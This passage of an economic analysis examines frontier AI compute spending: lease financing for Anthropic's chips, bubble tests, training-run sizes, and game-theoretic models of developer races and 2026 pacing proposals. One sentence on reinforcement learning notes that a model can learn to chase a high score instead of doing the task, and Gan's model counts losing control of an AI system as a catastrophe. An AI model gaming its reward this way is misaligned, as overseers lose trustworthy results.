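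Grogan also overstates the cloud companies' influence over developers' valuations. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led the funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Dubach. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of that year, four times what Amazon had invested by the end of 2024. Supplier investment may have helped Anthropic grow, but it can't account for most of what the company now spends.

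In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on long-lived assets than their operations brought in as cash, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Alphabet's nine-month surplus of $48.7 billion in 2025 became a deficit of $4.8 billion in 2026, according to Gibson. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan," though he acknowledged that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient.

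The 2025 episodes are a poor test of the financial-boom view. The four largest companies could pay for their data centres without borrowing, so they had little reason to adjust their budgets to credit terms. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow at $209 billion for the year to September 2025. By late 2026 most of them needed outside money, so interest rates should matter more to them from now on.

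### What lenders charged Anthropic

Investors committed $34.5 billion to supply Anthropic, a young AI developer, with more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, according to an August 2026 case study by Epoch AI. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders require a claim on the machines in case it stops paying.

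| Notes | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Senior | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Junior | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the machines, guarantees the senior notes. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It would then cover what the senior lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders would receive only what was left after the senior lenders were repaid.

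The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% overstates what Broadcom's guarantee is worth, because the A2 lenders also get repaid before the B lenders. If Anthropic defaulted when it still owed all $34.5 billion, and the machines sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would recover half their money even without the guarantee, and the junior lenders would get nothing. The senior notes would therefore pay a lower rate than the junior ones even if no one guaranteed them. If that rate were 7%, for example, the guarantee would account for 1.25 percentage points of the gap and seniority for the other 1.5.

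The guarantee is therefore worth at most the full gap of 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion of notes. This limit holds if the guarantee doesn't also protect the junior lenders, as it might if Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying.

The gap also suggests that these lenders charged for the risk of a default but didn't treat it as likely. If the A2 notes were completely safe and the B lenders would lose everything in a default, a 2.5% chance of default each year would make the two equally attractive, because 0.975 × 1.085 is about 1.0575. The lenders' own estimate may be lower, because they also want extra return for bearing risk, or higher, because the A2 notes aren't completely safe and the B lenders might recover something.

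Anthropic's data centres have similar financing. Five projects raised about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. An intermediary, Fluidstack, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI attributes the high rate partly to possible construction delays and to limits on what Google has promised.

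Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, and lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. The case also partly supports the financial-boom view, because lenders lent only $4.5 billion of the chip money without a guarantee, and the guarantor profits from the sale.

Such guarantees become riskier as their number grows. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers by 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share each time, its maximum exposure would approach $580 billion before any repayments. It would probably have to pay when several developers were in trouble at once and its own sales were falling.

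### Whether AI is in a bubble

A financial bubble is the part of an asset's price that its expected future income can't justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to look for one in each part of the AI industry, from chips to applications. Wang and Chen would estimate how much each company depends on AI and what its future income is worth. They would then test its share price for explosive growth, compare publicity and share sales with earnings, and check whether its investment can pay for itself. The results would place each part of the industry in one of four classes: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble.

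The last check is the most relevant to spending. A company's annual AI revenue has to cover the yearly loss in value of its equipment, its running costs and the return its investors require. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, pays $10 billion a year to run it, and has investors who require a 10% annual return. It needs $40 billion of revenue a year: $20 billion for the equipment's loss in value, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for investors. If newer chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the company needs about $53 billion a year.

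The price test is easier to misread. It is meant to detect periods in which a price rises faster the higher it gets, but a price can also rise this way because income is doing the same. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and expected it to seek at least $1.5 trillion by October. Over roughly the same period, the ratio of its value to its annualised revenue fell from about 40 to about 20. A test of the price alone might have detected a bubble even though the company was becoming cheaper relative to its sales.

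Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in highly valued private developers, application companies with little profit, and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in established infrastructure companies. They base this judgement on published evidence. They specify the statistical tests but don't run them, so they can't date a bubble or measure its size.

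Wang and Chen's confidence in infrastructure companies also depends on who the customers are. Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, which they cite as evidence of real demand, is mostly other companies' capital expenditure. They acknowledge this danger when they hypothesize that risk rises if each company's investment relies on demand from others that also rely on continued investment. They also call cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers to one that does. Such spending can be rational for each company and still earn a poor return for all of them, in which case rivalry would be one of the causes of the bubble.

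## Whether the money goes into larger training runs

Developers can compete by training larger models, running more experiments, or releasing models more often. If they mostly do the last two, competition could keep their total spending rising while their largest training run hardly grows.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP each. These totals include reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

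A training run of 10^26 FLOP is cheap compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $210 million at $3 an hour. Ten such runs would cost $2.1 billion, about a ninth of the $18.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

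The word "most" allows for larger runs among the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5 had all used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposed that the first Fable 5 model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same price, that run would cost about $630 million, still only 3% of the nine-month bill.

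The disclosure covers only Anthropic. McCandlish doesn't know how much compute its rivals use, and he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. The figures also support Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. But that change would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively. Anthropic therefore has no obvious reason to understate its runs.

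Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training data generated by AI models).

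### Better models from the same pretraining

Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining losses. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The table lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, both as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
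|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | – | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months with almost no change in loss, so the improvement must have come from later training.

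OpenAI's models allow a more direct comparison between a larger run and more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 on OpenAI's own scale, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's, but their capability scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, 10 points above GPT-4o. The best reasoning model, o3, scored 22 points above GPT-4o. A developer that wanted to overtake its rivals in early 2025 therefore had good reason to spend its next dollar on reinforcement learning.

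Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion for a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

Pretraining has improved quickly since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger runs could explain this, but better methods also lower the loss, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that methods accounted for much of the improvement at Anthropic. Capability scores haven't accelerated to the same extent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The philosopher Toby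 Ord suspects that the sudden change in OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### What developers do with the rest

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million, or 10%, of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The split is rough, partly because it relies on press reports of OpenAI's total spending. Grogan cites an estimate of $500 million for GPT-4.5 alone, which would leave nothing for the other released models.

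In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20 and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These figures don't show how much compute the largest training run used, and one week may not be typical.

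Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's total compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Rivalry can produce this pattern because a competing developer spends each dollar where it most improves its chance of winning. A larger run usually produces a larger model, which costs more each time a customer uses it. A better training method can improve a model without raising that cost, and the developer can reuse it in the next model. A developer whose rivals are improving their methods therefore has to run more experiments to keep up.

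Developers spend money on reinforcement learning both in the final round for a released model, which counts towards the size of that model's run, and in testing the tasks and scoring procedures beforehand. Anthropic maintains thousands of these tasks and procedures, and if one is flawed, a model can learn to seek a high score instead of doing the task.

Frequent releases use more compute too. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 by the end of November. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with additional pretraining. If so, Anthropic raised the model's capability score by 9.5 points without training a new model from scratch.

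A developer without competitors would also choose the cheapest way to improve its models, so a shift from larger runs to more experiments doesn't prove that rivalry drives the spending. For the same reason, small runs don't show that the race has ended. In a pure contest for a fixed prize, developers would put whatever they saved on training runs into other research.

### How algorithmic progress depends on compute

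If better methods have replaced larger runs as the main source of progress, it might seem that developers need less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain why this may be wrong. They model METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their two equations are

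*Y* = *F*(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*,

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, *A* measures how much better methods multiply its effect, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher *λ* means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once growth settles down, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*, which gives

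growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*),

where *γ* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If *C* and *E* grow at the same rate and that rate halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Algorithmic progress slows along with everything else, because experiments feed it.

The equation also applies to a developer that stops enlarging its runs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. The time horizon has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate. These figures imply that *λ*/*β* is about 1, so experiments and larger runs contribute about equally to progress. If the largest run stopped growing and experiments kept their old growth rate, the time horizon would double every 14 months. To restore the old pace,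 the developer would have to increase its experimental compute about elevenfold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families. They call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to level off at the top of the range. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, they predicted that AI agents would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, or in 2029 if the trend continued. They made that forecast in November 2025, before progress sped up in 2026.

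Their main model assumes that compute, not researchers' work, limits progress, so it rules out AI systems dramatically speeding up research without more chips. They also sketch a version in which both matter. In that version, if AI systems do more of the researchers' work, methods can keep improving quickly even when compute grows slowly.

However, faster researchers may increase demand for compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour, progress rises by 46%, and so does the benefit of each extra unit of compute. If the developer also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration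 from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

### When developers would return to larger runs

Developers will shift spending back to larger runs when an extra dollar spent there improves a model more than an extra dollar spent on experiments. Some methods make this shift more likely because they work better at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that discovers such a method gains more from it by training a larger model.

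The balance may also change as developers acquire more chips. OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT except GPT-5. Epoch AI expects that growth in run size could resume as the available compute outgrows training runs. New chips that run large models more cheaply would remove another reason to keep models small. And if rivals copy new methods within months, a larger run may be one of the few advantages that poorer developers can't match.

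Anthropic may already be preparing for this. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that the model will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the supposed size of the first Fable 5 run. At the price used above, the run would cost about $3.1 billion, nearly a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, although newer chips should make it cheaper. The guess is speculative, but if it is right, the largest run could quickly become a major expense again.

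### One race, two measurements

Suppose a developer's compute triples in a year while its largest run grows by half. The table shows two ways this could happen, in arbitrary units of compute.

| Use of compute | First year | Second year, more research | Second year, more customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Other research | 50 | 165 | 50 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 120 | 235 |
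| Total | 100 | 300 | 300 |

Someone who measured only the largest run would see growth of 50% in both cases. If that run grew from 6 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would stay below the 10^26 threshold that laws in California and New York use to identify frontier models. The race would seem to be slowing, even if the developer had tripled its research compute from 60 units to 180.

A developer's total electricity use doesn't show whether it is racing to improve its models or serving many new customers. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold, so each watt provided about a third more computing. At that rate of improvement, a developer that tripled its compute for either reason would need 2.25 times as much electricity.

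Only a breakdown of compute by use can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their invented example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. That research category includes both experiments and training runs, so it would show the tripling in the first case whatever the size of the largest run. Developers could still disguise research as something else, but Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

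### Frontier developers' share of the world's compute

Frontier AI developers probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, even counting the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used an estimated 10–15%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30%. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses. The rest of the world's AI compute runs open-weight models, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

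A race among frontier developers therefore can't directly explain most of the AI compute in use at the end of 2025. It may explain more of the spending since then, because cloud companies also build for demand they expect later.

Frontier developers can also expand by outbidding other users for existing compute, which doesn't add to the world's total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in hourly GPU prices in early 2026. When Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, that compute passed from one frontier developer to another.

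This kind of growth has a limit. If two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they could grow little faster than the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

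## What would make the demand collapse

Frontier developers can't keep quadrupling their compute while the world's supply only triples, but they could still buy more chips each year even if their compute grew more slowly. Demand would collapse only if they lost the incentive or the means to keep buying at near the present rate.

Research is the part of the demand most exposed to a collapse. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. If it had cut everything else by 90%, its bill would have fallen by about two thirds, to roughly $3 billion. Customers' use would then have to grow 3.4-fold to restore the old bill. That would take less than ten months if use grew almost fivefold a year, as Anthropic's revenue was doing in October, or about 21 months if use only doubled each year.

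The end of rivalry alone probably wouldn't cause such a deep cut, because a developer without rivals would still want better models. In the earlier example of a bet on transformative AI, a lone developer spent about half as much as three rivals together. But some customers keep buying more because the models keep improving, so a large cut in research could eventually slow their demand too.

Chip orders would fall by a larger percentage than demand for compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and users want 200 next year, 60 of them for frontier research. If no machines need replacing, users order 100 new units. Without the research demand, they want only 140 and order 40. Demand for compute is then 30% lower, but orders are 60% lower. Capital expenditure could therefore collapse while existing data centres stayed busy.

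### Gan's model of a race with a shared danger

Gan calculates how much research would survive if the race weakened or ended. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute between customers, safety research (fixed at 5%) and capability research, which makes their AI systems stronger. More capability research shortens the period but raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, that would destroy all three businesses.

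Each developer that survives has a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. If developer *n* finishes after *T*ₙ months, its chance of winning the prize is

*p*ₙ = e^(−*κT*ₙ) / (e^(−*κT*₁) + e^(−*κT*₂) + e^(−*κT*₃)),

where *κ* measures how much it helps to arrive early. Gan uses a *κ* of 0.075, so a head start of one month multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. The prize accounts for half of the industry's total value.

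A developer will accept another month's delay if it reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the necessary reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

- **One rule for everyone: 0.25%.** If all three developers slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change. A month's delay costs them only the return that investors could have earned in that month, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
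- **Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize: 0.75%.** Each developer still loses 0.25% by waiting a month. But its own research causes only a third of the industry's danger, so the hurdle is three times as high.
- **A race: 8.3%.** Waiting a month now also costs a developer 2.5% through worse odds of winning. The total cost is 2.75%, and the hurdle is again three times that.

For *N* developers, the racing hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly return that investors require and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Developers slow down until another month of delay would reduce the danger by less than their hurdle.

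| Case | Compute used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, with the contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, if speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

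Research also falls to 0.06% if every developer publishes its findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each developer's research moves all of them closer to the danger, so each has reason to consider the whole danger rather than a third of it.

The 50% in the table is Gan's assumption about how much of their compute three racing developers would use for capability research. Gan then chose the value of *κ* that produces this result. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore illustrates how rivalry could sustain research but doesn't estimate how much it does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, developers would still use 5.2% of their compute for research when speed doesn't affect the prize. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces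 the assumed 50%.

The 0.06% figure also depends on Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than the compute they started with. For the same reason, the model can't show a collapse in total demand for compute. Any compute moved out of research goes to customers, and Gan leaves out what those customers pay.

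### When coming first stops paying

If models became interchangeable, the best one would earn little more than the second best, and developers would have little reason to outspend one another. They would pay only for improvements that earned back their cost before rivals copied them.

The warning sign is a falling gross margin on the best models while their use keeps growing. Anthropic's margin was still about 85% in the first half of 2026. At a margin of 50%, the same use would have brought in $4.8 billion instead of $16.3 billion, which is less than its $8.9 billion compute bill. Customers would have had to use about 2.7 times as much for Anthropic to cover that bill.

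Open publication could make them so, but Gan lists reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. A developer can publish late, keeping its head start until then, and can withhold some of its research. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which the model ignores.

This trigger would reduce research without necessarily reducing total compute use, because lower prices would lead customers to buy more AI.

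### When nobody can catch the leader

A developer might instead get so far ahead that its rivals gave up, which is the discouragement effect at its strongest. The leader could then cut its own research, since nobody would be close enough to overtake it. An early sign would be a developer choosing to build its main products on a rival's model even though it could afford to compete. A later sign would be a fall in the leader's research spending.

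Neither had happened by the autumn of 2026. In October, the best public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within a couple of points of each other. But a developer that kept its strongest model for internal use could have a large lead that rivals couldn't see, and they would then keep spending as if they were level with it.

Mergers could also weaken the race, but how much depends on how the race is modeled. Going from three equal developers to two leaves total spending unchanged in an all-pay auction but lowers it by a quarter in a Tullock contest. In Gan's model, the remaining two cut research from 50% of their compute to 11%.

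Part of that fall comes from how Gan divides the danger among developers. When three developers become two, each one's share rises from a third to a half, which gives it more reason to slow down. Gan also gives a version in which the danger from each developer's research stays the same when another leaves. The hurdle then falls only to 7.5%, compared with 5.0% in the main version, and Gan's other results imply that research would stay above 25% of compute. Both versions assume that the missing developer's chips are gone. In a real merger, the combined company would keep them and might become a stronger competitor.

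A merger between two of the three leading developers would be the clearest sign of a collapse in demand. SpaceX's ownership of xAI doesn't count, because SpaceX wasn't a competing developer. For now, the number of developers near the top of the LM Arena ratings is growing.

### When money runs short

Lenders could stop the race even if every developer still wanted to win it, because most of the largest cloud companies now need outside money to build at the planned rate. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on contracts with those cloud companies.

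But limiting what each developer can spend doesn't always reduce total spending. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed this for all-pay auctions with a cap on each bid in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). The table applies their result to two developers.

| Most that each developer can spend | Expected total if the prize is worth 100 to one and 50 to the other | Expected total if it is worth 100 to both |
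|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| 24 | 48 | 48 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 |

With no spending limit, the developer that values the prize at 50 stays out half the time, because its rival can always outbid it. A limit of 24 removes that advantage. If both spend 24, each wins half the time, so the weaker developer expects to receive 25, for a profit of 1. Both therefore always spend the full 24, and average total spending rises from 37.5 to 48. For these two developers, only a limit below 18.75 reduces total spending. If they value the prize equally, any limit below 50 does.

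The result is different if lenders refuse only one developer. Suppose two developers both value the prize at 100, but one can't spend more than 24. The other can always win by spending slightly more than 24, so the limited developer stays out 76% of the time. Their expected total spending falls from 100 to 24, half of what they would spend if both faced that limit. A loss of confidence in one leading developer could therefore do more to end a race than tighter credit for everyone.

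An early warning would be lenders charging higher interest on debt that no supplier guarantees, or suppliers such as Broadcom refusing to guarantee more debt. Credit was still available in the autumn of 2026, though lenders charged more where they had less protection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that at the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so the delay wasn't a sign that investors had refused it money.

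### When belief fades, or the technology arrives

Developers' spending can fall much faster than their confidence that they can build transformative AI. In the earlier example, transformative AI was worth $10 trillion, and developers had a 50% chance of building it if they spent $2.5 trillion in total. Suppose they come to think there is only a 50% chance that current methods can ever produce it, which halves the value of the prize to $5 trillion.

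| Expected value of the prize | Spending by one developer | Total spending by three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $2.5 trillion | 0 | 0 |

When the expected prize halves, the three rivals cut their spending by about two thirds, and when it falls by three quarters, they stop pursuing it. Rivalry doesn't prevent this, because the prize would cost more to pursue than it is likely to return. They would continue any spending that customers' purchases justify.

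If belief were fading, developers would probably stop signing contracts for more compute than they expected customers to pay for. Disappointing results from several large training runs would be an earlier warning. In late 2026 the evidence pointed the other way. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR's measurements at Anthropic also showed an acceleration.

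The arrival of transformative AI could end the race if the winner's lead were permanent, but it probably wouldn't reduce total demand for compute. If an AI system could do an hour of work worth $50 with $5 of compute, employers would want to run as many copies as they could until wages fell or compute became more expensive. Developers might also need more compute for research, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. One sign that transformative AI was near would be AI systems that could carry out the most important parts of model training unaided. METR found in October that they couldn't yet do so.

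### When developers expect each other to slow down

An agreement reduces a developer's spending if it changes what the developer expects its rivals to do. A promise from only one company may have little effect. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if all three followed the same rule.

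A promise by all three wouldn't hold in this model either, because each would gain by breaking it. At 0.06%, another month's delay reduces the danger by only 0.25%, and a racing developer will wait only for a reduction of at least 8.3%.

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other, which can make restraint last without an outside enforcer. In this model, safety improves at a constant rate below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

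Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and safety improves at half their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no risk. If getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster, both are better off keeping pace with it once that risk exceeds 5% a year.

Even if both firms would benefit from holding back, or "pacing", they may still race, because each might do even better by going ahead while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, since firms then give up less growth by holding back.

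At intermediate risk, an agreement could work without penalties if it convinced each firm that the other would hold back. It wouldn't end all the spending, because in the pacing equilibrium only the leader waits, and a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up.

Hidden progress makes an understanding between rival firms harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it releases them. The longer it waits to release them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the understanding.

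In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will race past a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If they detect a stop slowly enough, the firms may race forever. But faster detection can make matters worse when firms only partly trust each other, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first.

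Developers do hide their progress, and the information that would reassure a rival can also help it, which is why Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's October assessment. OpenAI nevertheless published its pretraining losses in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

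### What developers proposed in 2026

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Developers would know more about each other after the first step, but only the second and third would limit their speed.

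On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

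In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3%. If audits led all three developers to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Without that rule, however, the two kinds of research would use all their compute, leaving none for customers. No company that needed revenue would choose this, so the model probably exaggerates how far developers would offset the accord's benefits.

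*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. A developer could use its chips to serve customers during such a wait, so a speed limit might slow research much more than it reduces spending on compute.

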